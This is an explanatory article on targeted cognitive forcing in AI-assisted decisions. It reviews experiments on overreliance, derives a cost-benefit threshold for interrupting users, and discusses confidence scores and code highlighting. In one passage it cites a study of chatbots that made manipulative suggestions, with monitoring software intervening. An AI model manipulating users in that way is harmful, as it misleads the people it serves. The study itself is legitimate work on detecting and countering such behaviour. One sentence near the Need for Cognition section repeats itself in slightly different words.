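# Adaptive cognitive forcing: making people stop and think only when an AI output is risky or uncertain

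## What is cognitive forcing, and why use it only some of the time?

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting or rejecting advice from an AI system. The person might have to give an answer before seeing the AI's, or wait through a short delay. Uniform forcing applies the step to every case. Targeted forcing (also called adaptive or selective forcing) applies it only to cases picked by a rule or model, called the trigger. In some experiments, uniform forcing has led people to accept wrong advice less often, but it takes time and effort, and people tend to dislike it. Targeted forcing is meant to keep the benefit while reducing these drawbacks.

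In AI-assisted decisions, such as loan approvals and medical diagnoses, software makes a recommendation and a person has the final word. Accepting wrong advice from the AI is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. Suppose someone who has to watch their blood sugar photographs a plate of food, and an app identifies the item with the most carbohydrate. If the app picks the carrots when the answer is the potatoes, and the user accepts this, they are overrelying on it. If the app correctly picks the potatoes and the user overrules it, they are underrelying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same definitions and warns that, with a very accurate system, people can score well by agreeing with everything, which is compliance and involves no judgement. Most of these systems are built in the hope of complementarity, where the person and the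 AI together score higher than either would alone.

People follow wrong advice, and expertise only partly protects them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

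Paying people to be accurate does not seem to fix this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by 16 to 18 percentage points, and higher stakes did not significantly change the drop. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the headline figures, with accuracy falling from 27% to 9% and willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%.

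A common remedy is to show people why the AI recommends what it does, so that they can notice bad reasoning. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people avoid the effort of checking every explanation and instead rely on a general impression of how good the AI is. An explanation can even make things worse, because its presence makes the AI look competent. The argument draws on dual-process theory, which separates fast, habitual thinking from slow, analytical thinking, which people use sparingly. The paper's own remedy comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt habitual thinking just before a doctor commits to a diagnosis.

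### The usual forms

In the answer-first form, the person makes a decision unaided, then sees the advice and may revise. This guards against anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion before forming a view pulls a person's judgment toward it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built a chatbot version that has users draft a tentative reply before they see the model's.

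A simpler method is to delay the advice for a fixed time, in the hope that the person will use the time to think. A milder method shows the advice only when the person clicks a button. People may read advice more carefully when they have asked for it. They may also resent it less, since unsolicited advice that contradicts a person's first idea can provoke resistance.

The last common form asks for a reason against the advice, or at least a look at what it rests on. Doctors may have to rule out an alternative diagnosis explicitly. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to AI-written plans: users had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps, or work out what would happen if a key step failed. (Ghosh and colleagues describe the 2021 experiment as a test of asking people why the AI might be wrong. It wasn't; Buçinca and colleagues tested the other three forms.)

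### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed data from 199 of them. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so someone guessing at random would find the main carbohydrate source about 10% of the time and get the full answer right about 1% of the time.

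The researchers used a simulated AI, which let them control its mistakes. It recognised the main carbohydrate source in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrates, even though that one contained few. Participants who looked at the picture with any care had a fair chance of catching the error.

Participants worked through two blocks of meals, each under a different one of six conditions. One condition had no AI. Two were ordinary explanation designs. The first showed the suggestion with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity, and the second added a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. The other three were forcing designs, in which participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked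 a button to see it.

When the advice was wrong, participants found the main carbohydrate source 8% of the time with explanations, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI. So forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Overreliance, the share of these meals for which people picked the AI's wrong ingredient, fell from 64% with explanations to 48% with forcing. The full answer was much harder: participants got it 3% of the time with explanations, 9% with forcing, and 18% with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

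Over all meals, the advantage disappeared, and participants found the carbohydrate source 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing. Both groups did better than people working alone (42%) but much worse than the AI alone (75%), so there was no complementarity.

### Why a large gain nearly vanished

Detection of wrong advice more than tripled while overall accuracy hardly moved, partly because the advice was wrong in only a quarter of cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which also used an AI that was right 75% of the time, gives the team's accuracy as 0.75*x* + 0.25*y*. In the meal task, *x* is the share of correct choices when the advice is right and *y* is the share when it is wrong. Forcing raised *y* by 19 points, which alone would raise overall accuracy by a little under 5 points.

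But the total rose by only 1 point, so something must have gone the other way. Buçinca and colleagues do not give *x*, but their other figures imply it:

| Share finding the main carbohydrate source | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong | Meals where the AI was right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Explanations | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Forcing | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

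With forcing, people seem to have done about 5 points worse on the meals where the AI was right, perhaps because some of them thought it over and rejected good advice, or never clicked to see it. This estimate is rough because the published averages have standard errors of two or three points, and the true loss could be close to zero or noticeably larger.

By the same formula, if an AI is right three times out of four, a design must gain three points of accuracy when the AI is wrong for every point it loses when the AI is right, just to break even. Making people more suspicious won't do that. The designs compared in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which varied how the AI presented its advice, mostly changed how often people agreed with the AI and hardly changed how well they told good advice from bad. Forcing in the meal experiment did better, gaining nearly four points for each one lost, but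 this is only slightly above break-even. If the forcing step had appeared only on meals where the AI was wrong, the same figures would give an overall accuracy of about 61%, though no real trigger could be that accurate.

### What it costs, and whom it helps

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also said they would be slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but this difference was not statistically significant, and they found the task almost equally difficult with both. These differences are fairly small. People also handled wrong advice best with the systems they trusted and liked least, and this correlation is stronger evidence of a trade-off.

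The study did not include time as an outcome measure, but waiting 30 seconds on each of 13 meals adds up to six and a half minutes, and the whole study took 15 minutes on average. Chen and Gero measured the burden of friction more directly by having 24 people do short writing tasks with six kinds of chatbot friction, applied at every turn. All six raised workload and made the tasks take longer, but they also made people feel that the text was more their own.

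Buçinca and colleagues then checked who had benefited by splitting participants by Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats it as a stable trait and cites consistent evidence that high scorers seek out more information and process it more deeply. In the meal experiment, forcing helped both halves find the carbohydrate source when the advice was wrong, with success rates rising from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Only the high scorers improved significantly on the full answer (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for low scorers).

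Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. That conclusion seems a little strong to me, because the two groups had similar gains on the easier measure.

That is a strong reading of the numbers, given that the two groups had similar gains on the easier measure. In the ratings, high scorers liked the forcing designs significantly less than the explanation designs (3.44 against 3.75), while low scorers showed no significant preference. Buçinca and colleagues suggested that people who enjoy effort less might therefore accept stricter forcing and gain more from it.

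### Mixed results since

Newer trials have not settled whether uniform forcing works outside tasks like this one. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors, in five writing tasks. Overreliance was lowest among people who had to identify an assumption and highest among those who had to imagine a step failing. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who faced no forcing. After the researchers adjusted for individual differences and for the task, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no forcing. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

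Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment also suggests caution about targeting, because choosing when to intervene helps only if the intervention works. Their software monitored chatbot conversations and intervened only when it detected manipulation. Without any intervention, people went along with 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. A warning they could dismiss cut this to 53.7%. A version that forced them to write a reply gave 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either no intervention or the plain warning. With 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

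### Forcing on selected cases

The proposal to target forcing comes from the 2021 paper itself. Buçinca and colleagues worried that people would refuse to use systems that made them work harder, so they suggested keeping the most effective forcing steps for the small fraction of cases where a model predicts they would substantially improve the final decision. Such a model would have to estimate how well a person and an AI will do together on a case, with and without the step. They said it should consider the AI's uncertainty about the case and the person's cognitive motivation. Later designs also use the stakes of the decision as a third main kind of trigger.

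An uncertainty trigger fires when the AI's confidence is low. It depends on calibration, which is how well the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the AI is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The trigger will miss errors the AI makes with high confidence. Displaying the uncertainty may not be enough either. In the meal experiment, one explanation design displayed it only when the AI was unsure, and its users did not do significantly better than those who saw the plain explanation.

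A stakes trigger makes people stop and think when a mistake would have serious consequences, however confident the AI is. People may also put up with more friction in such cases. One expert told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that professionals in healthcare or law may be willing to engage with this friction, while consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which software recognises tasks that require critical thinking and intervenes only on those.

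A user trigger depends on either a lasting trait of the person, such as Need for Cognition, or what they are doing at the time. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, point out that a fixed delay is wasted on someone who has already engaged with the task. In their trial with 398 participants, a writing assistant coached people from the start but would not write text for them until their essay contained a position and a supporting claim. For a comparison group, the text-writing feature unlocked after a matched delay, whatever they had written. Total time did not differ significantly between conditions. People who had unlocked the feature by writing were faster than the comparison group at a later error-checking task, and about as accurate. However, Su and colleagues recruited the comparison group separately, so the test was not fully randomised.

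Designers can combine these signals, and they can choose which kind of help to give as well as whether to interrupt. A policy is a rule that selects a type of help based on the current case, AI and user. Some researchers now train policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the rule according to its results.

Two rates measure how well a trigger distinguishes wrong AI outputs from correct ones. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs on which it fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs on which it fires. Uniform forcing fires on every output, so both rates are 100%. Targeted forcing is meant to lower the false-alarm rate without lowering the hit rate too much.

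## When is an interruption worth its cost?

No real trigger fires on every wrong output and on none of the correct ones, so designers have to decide how many needless interruptions they will accept for each error caught. They can do this by comparing what a forcing step is likely to gain on a case with what it is likely to cost. The step is worth using when

*p* × *g* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *M* + *c*

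The left side is the expected gain from catching a wrong output. The right side is the expected loss from putting someone off a correct one, plus the time and annoyance of the interruption, which the user bears whether the output is right or wrong. The table gives each term's meaning and its value in the 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with every wrong decision counted as a loss of 1.

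| Term | Meaning | Meal experiment |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the AI is wrong on this case | 0.25 on average |
| *g* | Chance, if the AI is wrong, that the step turns an accepted error into a correct decision | about 0.19 |
| *L* | Loss from accepting the error | 1 |
| *h* | Chance, if the AI is right, that the step makes the user abandon correct advice | about 0.05 |
| *M* | Loss from abandoning correct advice | 1 |
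| *c* | Cost of the step in time and annoyance | unknown |

The figure for *g* is the rise in correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong (from 8% to 27%), and the figure for *h* is the estimated fall on meals where the AI was right (from 72% to 67%). Both are net changes, so forcing could have helped some people and hurt others within each figure.

Solving the inequality for *p* gives a threshold. The step is worth using when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds

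(*h* × *M* + *c*) / (*g* × *L* + *h* × *M*)

If the step took no time or effort, the threshold based on the meal figures would be 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. The AI was wrong on 25% of meals, just above that threshold, so forcing on every meal gained only about one percentage point.

*g* counts only errors that the person would otherwise have accepted, because someone who would have spotted the mistake anyway gains nothing from the interruption. With explanations alone, participants accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time, so a gain of 19 points means that forcing led them to correct roughly 30% of the errors they would have accepted. Their other wrong answers hardly changed (27% with explanations, 26% with forcing).

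### Where the rule comes from

This kind of rule began with software that offers help unprompted. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz described LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or do nothing.

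Horvitz gave a utility, a value between 0 and 1, to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user does or doesn't want help. If *p* is the chance that the user wants help, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form but uses the two utilities for not acting. The threshold is the value of *p* at which the two expected utilities are equal. The same calculation applies to forcing if "the AI is wrong" replaces "the user wants help". Compared with doing nothing, the forcing step gains *g* × *L* − *c* if the AI is wrong and loses *h* × *M* + *c* if the AI is right. Setting the expected utilities equal gives the threshold above.

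Horvitz's threshold depends on the situation. It rises when someone is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm. Being in a hurry lowers it, because the person loses more by not getting useful help. With forcing, hurry could easily raise the threshold instead, because the forced step itself takes time.

LookOut could also ask users whether they wanted help. A needless question is usually less disruptive than a needless action, but asking is less useful than acting when the user does want help. The software therefore has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. A forcing interface could similarly use a light step at moderate risk and a strict one at high risk, provided the strict step catches more errors. The meal experiment gives little evidence that it would, since its three forcing designs did not differ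 significantly.

Users could also set LookOut's thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that any threshold chosen this way implies some view of the drawbacks and benefits, even if nobody has worked them out. With the meal figures, interrupting whenever the AI's confidence is below 70% makes sense only if about 45 interruptions are as bad as one wrong decision. A designer who chose that threshold may never have made this comparison, and might disagree with it.

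*Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, another 1999 paper, treats the cost of interrupting more fully. In it, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel considered notifications about new email. They proposed inferring what a user was concentrating on from evidence such as appointments, the time of day, sounds in the office and computer activity. The expected cost of an alert was then an average over the user's possible states of attention. Its benefit depended on how long the user would otherwise have taken to check their email, so an alert about a message they were about to read anyway was worth little. The same reasoning limits *g* to errors the person would have missed. Unlike an email alert, though, a forcing step can't wait until the user is free, because it has to come at the moment of decision.

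### What code suggestions added

Programming assistants provided far more data on when to interrupt. They propose code as the programmer types, and every suggestion takes time to read, even if the programmer rejects it. Mozannar and colleagues, in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used data from 535 programmers to predict which suggestions they would accept, so that an assistant could hide the rest. One model predicts from the existing code before the assistant generates a suggestion, and a second also uses the suggestion itself. On past data, the method would have hidden a significant fraction of the suggestions that programmers rejected. Estimating the programmer's state, which the software cannot observe directly, was important to the prediction.

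LookOut relied on utilities that its designers or users had set. Mozannar and colleagues showed how a system can instead learn from people's behaviour when to interrupt them. They also found that using acceptance as the reward can lead to worse suggestions. This problem is more serious for forcing, because overreliance is a kind of acceptance. A trigger trained to maximise acceptance would tend not to fire when it is needed most, when people are about to accept wrong advice.

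Several companies have since tested selective display on real users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that a new model for the code editor Cursor makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found in an experiment that suppressing some suggestions reduced dismissals per user by 22.4% but made the system slower. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) found that filtering suggestions raised the acceptance rate but reduced the proportion of code that the assistant completed. These results show that selective display can reduce unwanted interruptions, but they provide little evidence about overreliance, since programmers can accept code that is wrong.

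*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user and sometimes need to ask what the user wants. The agent asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve its final choice by more than the penalty for asking. The method accounts separately for the ambiguity of the request, the seriousness of a mistake and the user's effort. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a medical condition, worth 10. When the penalty for asking was low, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best rule based on confidence alone. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. A confidence rule has to be retuned for each task because it treats a 1-point mistake and a 10-point mistake alike.

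This calculation has no equivalent of *h*, because an agent that reasons well can ignore an unhelpful answer. On average, the only downside of a question is the user's effort. A forcing step can also make the decision itself worse, so the rule for forcing needs the extra term *h*.

### Which terms the triggers estimate

An uncertainty trigger estimates *p* and treats everything else as fixed. If the AI is well calibrated, *p* is 1 minus its confidence. If it isn't, a threshold derived from how bad different mistakes are can do worse than a simple cut-off. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied when an assistant should offer unrequested help, using a score that combines the share of its offers that were wanted with the share of chances to help that it caught. With uncalibrated probabilities, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 scored 80.7, while two thresholds derived from how bad different mistakes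 are scored 70.3 and 46.8. The complete system, with extra training and calibrated probabilities, scored 86.6.

A stakes trigger estimates *L* and *M*. If accepting an error were ten times as bad as abandoning correct advice, and the step still took no time or effort, the threshold in the meal task would fall from 21% to under 3%, so it would be worth interrupting people even when the AI was 95% sure.

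But higher stakes do not always justify more forcing. If *L* and *M* rise together, the only change is that *c* matters less. With the meal figures, if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the threshold would never fall below 21%, however important the decision. If the AI were wrong on 10% of cases, forcing would correct about 19 errors per 1,000 cases but make people abandon about 45 pieces of correct advice. Forcing would then do more harm than good, and higher stakes would increase the net harm.

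Whether to interrupt depends on whether accepting wrong advice is worse than rejecting correct advice, which can vary with the advice as well as the field. If an AI reading a scan reports no tumour, wrongly accepting that may be far worse than wrongly doubting it and ordering another test. But if the AI correctly reports a tumour, dismissing the report is the serious mistake.

A user trigger can estimate *g*, *h* or *c*. The meal experiment allows a rough comparison of people with high and low Need for Cognition:

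| Need for Cognition | *g* | *h* | Threshold if *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.21 | 0.04 | 17% |
| Low | 0.17 | 0.07 | 29% |

Since the AI was wrong on 25% of meals, forcing on every meal would be worthwhile for high scorers but not for low scorers. The overall scores are consistent with this. With forcing rather than explanations, high scorers went from 66% to 68% and low scorers from 45% to 44%. These changes were not statistically significant, and the underlying averages have standard errors of three or four points, so the numbers are too imprecise to base a trigger on. They do illustrate how the best threshold could differ between people who use the same AI for the same task.

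Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, tested a more detailed user model, though only on simulated users. These users had to remember an object they had seen and use it to choose the right exit from a maze. An assistant estimated from each user's movements how quickly they forgot things. It could do nothing, remind them of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, remind moderately forgetful users, and direct those who forgot almost at once. Reminders were little use to the most forgetful users, who soon forgot them too, so *g* in the rule was close to zero for that kind of help. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a simpler system for real programmers, which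 uses only the programmer's behaviour, and not the AI's confidence, to decide whether to show a suggestion.

The cost *c* is hard to measure, and the number of interruptions captures only part of it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) assigns each question from an AI agent a cost of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is not worth asking, both as rated by a language model. When human judges compared conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time. Limiting agents to between one and three questions per task cut the total cost by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with no limit. The users in these tasks were simulated, but the result suggests that a few interruptions can provide most of the benefit.

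Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences in how much people mind interruptions. They calculated the break-even cost, at which a user would be indifferent between two policies. The same approach works for the meal task, where the cost *c* is also unknown.

### A worked example

Suppose the forcing step in the meal task appeared only when a trigger fired. On average, each hit would add 0.19 correct decisions and each false alarm would remove 0.05. The score for finding the main carbohydrate source would then be

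0.56 + (0.25 × hit rate × 0.19) − (0.75 × false-alarm rate × 0.05)

| Where the step appears | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cases interrupted | Score | Interruptions per extra correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.56 | – |
| Every case | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.57 | 100 |
| Random cases | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.56 | 100 |
| Cases chosen by an imperfect trigger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.58 | 14 |
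| Only cases where the AI is wrong | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.61 | 5 |

In an example of 100 meals, the AI is wrong on 25, and the imperfect trigger fires on 15 of those. The AI is right on the other 75, and the trigger fires on 15 of those too, so half of its 30 interruptions are needless. The interruptions when the AI is wrong add 2.85 correct decisions and the needless ones remove 0.75, which raises the total from 56 to about 58.

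This trigger misses 40% of the AI's errors but still does better than forcing on every meal. The AI is wrong on half the meals where the trigger fires, well above the 21% threshold, and on 10 of the 70 where it doesn't (14%), which is below it. If the hit rate stayed the same, the false-alarm rate could rise to almost 0.5 before the trigger scored no better than uniform forcing.

The three approaches differ more in how much each interruption achieves. If the step were a 30-second wait, uniform forcing would require 50 minutes of waiting per extra correct decision. The imperfect trigger would require about 7 minutes, and a perfect one under 3. A user might accept 7 minutes of waiting to avoid a mistake with their medication, but probably not to choose a better lunch.

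The accuracy gains are much less certain than the time savings. The estimate of *h* depends on the overall difference between forcing and explanations, which was not significant in the experiment. If *h* were zero, forcing on every meal would score 0.61, as high as perfect targeting. The imperfect trigger would score 0.59, so using it would save time but reduce accuracy. If *h* were 0.10, forcing on every meal would score 0.53 and the imperfect trigger 0.57. Whether targeting is more accurate than forcing on every meal therefore depends largely on how often forcing puts people off good advice, which the experiment measured only indirectly.

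The example also combines averages over three forcing designs and many different meals. It assumes that people can correct the errors a trigger catches as easily as the ones it misses, which may be false. For example, an AI might be least confident about blurry pictures, which people would also struggle with. The trigger would then have a good hit rate, but *g* would be lower on the cases where it fired.

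Finally, the calculation assumes that targeting doesn't affect the cases without an interruption, but people might take the absence of a warning as a sign that the AI is right. It also treats each case separately. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) argues that steps like these change the state of the interaction and have delayed effects, so a system should choose them with later turns in mind. People may find the tenth interruption of the day more annoying than the first and think less about it. If so, *c* rises and *g* falls as the day goes on, and a threshold that was right in the morning will be too low by the afternoon.

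## Can the AI's own uncertainty pick the right moments?

An uncertainty trigger needs a confidence score for every output, a check on whether the scores match the AI's real accuracy, and a threshold below which the forcing step appears. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea some support, reporting that researchers have detected false statements from language models by measuring the models' uncertainty.

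To check the AI's confidence scores, developers need a set of cases with known answers. They sort the AI's answers into bands by confidence, then compare each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If only 60% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right, the AI is overconfident in that band, and developers can correct for this by treating 80% as 60%. The correction works only if new cases resemble the ones in the check.

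Besides being well calibrated, the AI's confidence scores have to be lower, on the whole, for wrong answers than for right ones. An AI that is right in 75% of cases and reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a trigger based on them would fire either always or never.

### A calibrated trigger at work

Suppose an AI gives 1,800 answers with perfectly calibrated confidence, spread evenly from 50% to 95%, and a forcing step appears whenever confidence falls below 70%. The step appears on 800 answers with an average confidence of 60%, so 480 are right and 320 are wrong. The other 1,000 answers average 82.5%, so 825 are right and 175 are wrong.

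The trigger therefore interrupts people on 44% of cases and catches 65% of the errors (320 out of 495). It also interrupts them on 37% of the correct answers (480 out of 1,305). Other thresholds give different trade-offs:

| Interrupt below | Cases interrupted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | 22% | 36% | 17% |
| 70% confidence | 44% | 65% | 37% |
| 80% confidence | 67% | 85% | 60% |
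| 90% confidence | 89% | 97% | 86% |

Researchers often summarise this trade-off in one number, the AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI in this example would score only about 0.69, despite being perfectly calibrated.

A trigger of this quality could still be useful. If each interruption helped and harmed people as often as forcing did in the meal experiment, interrupting only when the AI's confidence was below 70% would add about 37 correct decisions with 800 interruptions. Interrupting on all 1,800 cases would add about 29.

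### Overconfidence and confident errors

Now suppose the AI is just as accurate but understates its chance of being wrong by a third, so that it reports 80% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. With the threshold still at 70%, the step appears on only 200 answers, and 95 of those are wrong. The hit rate drops from 65% to 19%, and the false-alarm rate from 37% to 8%. If the AI understated its chance of error by half, its lowest reported confidence would be 75%, and the step would never appear.

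Developers can easily fix this kind of overconfidence once they have measured it. The scores still rank the answers correctly by reliability, so raising the threshold to 80% restores the original results exactly.

Errors that get the same scores as correct answers are much harder to deal with. If 100 of the calibrated AI's correct answers above the threshold in the earlier example became wrong because the facts had changed since its training, its confidence in them would stay the same. The hit rate would fall from 65% to 54%, and no new threshold could single out the extra errors. Recalibrating would lower the reported confidence of every answer in that range, right or wrong, so catching more of the errors would also mean interrupting people on more correct answers.

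A well-calibrated AI makes confident errors too. One in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence is wrong, and a trigger set at 70% misses every one of them. To catch these, an interface needs some other reason to interrupt, such as the stakes of the decision. (Some studies of adaptive help avoid the problem by assuming that the system already has a reliable signal of when it is wrong.)

### Where the score comes from

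A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities are the source of a confidence score that takes the least extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. Uncertainty is higher when many tokens share the probability than when one token has nearly all of it. Entropy is a common measure of this spread.

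High entropy does not always mean an error. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a model names a new variable in a program, it has many acceptable names to choose from, so each one has a low probability. *SpanUQ* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate uncertainty score because it was not the most predictable continuation. The year is wrong and should be 1903, but a single score for the whole sentence would not show that the year is the doubtful part. Scoring each phrase separately does, with an uncertainty of 0.81 for the year and no more than 0.12 for the other two phrases.

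*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports how well token entropy separates right from wrong programs. The AUROC was 0.716 when the score used only the code, close to the 0.69 in the worked example. A trigger based on this score would probably face a similar trade-off, interrupting people on roughly a third of the correct programs to catch about two thirds of the wrong ones. When the score used only the comments, which are notes for human readers, the AUROC was 0.375. That is worse than guessing, because the comments in wrong programs tended to have *lower* entropy than those in right ones. Averaging entropy over everything the model writes can therefore hide a useful signal.

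Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. This can reveal problems that token probabilities miss. As *Code-MUE* (2026) explains, a model can be highly confident about the next keyword in a program and still be uncertain about the program's overall logic. Two programs can also look different but do the same thing, so the paper's method runs the programs and compares their behaviour. It doesn't need access to the model's internals or a known correct answer.

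*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) used disagreement among a model's answers to find made-up passages in several languages. In one example, it found the made-up passage but also flagged others that were fine, which would be false alarms in a forcing interface. Generating several answers also takes extra computing and could delay the advice. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree, and the mistake will look like a confident answer.

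Developers can also ask the model how confident it is, and it can reply with a percentage or with hedging words such as "probably". This works with any chatbot, but the model generates its stated confidence the same way as the rest of its text. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite several studies in which such language did not necessarily reflect whether the content was true. They also cite evidence that separate models trained to estimate confidence are often better calibrated than a language model's own stated confidence.

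A separate model trained on records of past mistakes or corrections can predict errors directly, so its score reflects what people have had to fix. But someone has to collect those records, and the model may do badly on new kinds of mistakes.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two of these scores on 30 programmers, who had to repair faulty code written by Codex, an OpenAI model. The researchers used Codex in 2022, and some of its code contained basic errors that current models rarely make. Each programmer did one short task with plain code, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to change.

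To find out what people were likely to change, the researchers had first given the same code to other programmers, six for each task. They highlighted whatever at least four of the six had edited. They then set the probability threshold at about 0.69 so that both methods highlighted almost the same amount of text (203 and 205 characters). The two versions therefore differed in where the highlights were but hardly in how much text they covered.

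The probability highlights often landed on correct code and missed obvious errors, such as a function with the wrong name. In a base-7 conversion task, the main fault was a stray "0" that the program added to every result. The edit-based highlights marked only that character, while the probability highlights marked correct keywords such as "if" and "return".

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
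|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability highlights, but only marginally faster than with none. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since 70% of programmers ran out of time when they had no highlights or probability highlights, compared with 44% when they had edit-based ones.

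Edit-based highlights changed what programmers did, but probability highlights made little difference. Programmers changed about 65% of the tokens marked by edit-based highlights, but only 47% of the same tokens when they were unmarked. For probability highlights, the figures were 26% and 23%. One programmer said of the probability highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". False alarms can make people stop paying attention to the trigger. People can't skip a forcing step as easily as a highlight, but they may well rush through it for the same reason.

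The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, a big advantage that a real product would lack. The experiment shows that accurate highlights can help, but not that software could produce equally accurate ones for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested training a more general predictor on records of what programmers change. Token scores may help with this. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites research in which high-uncertainty code tokens were significantly more likely to be wrong.

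Even accurate highlights did not explain what was wrong, and one programmer could not tell whether to delete the marked code or add to it. In the base-7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" made the code pass the tests but left a rarer error. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights made this mistake, about the same proportion as in the other groups, but they submitted their code sooner. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that they trusted the highlights to mark everything that needed fixing.

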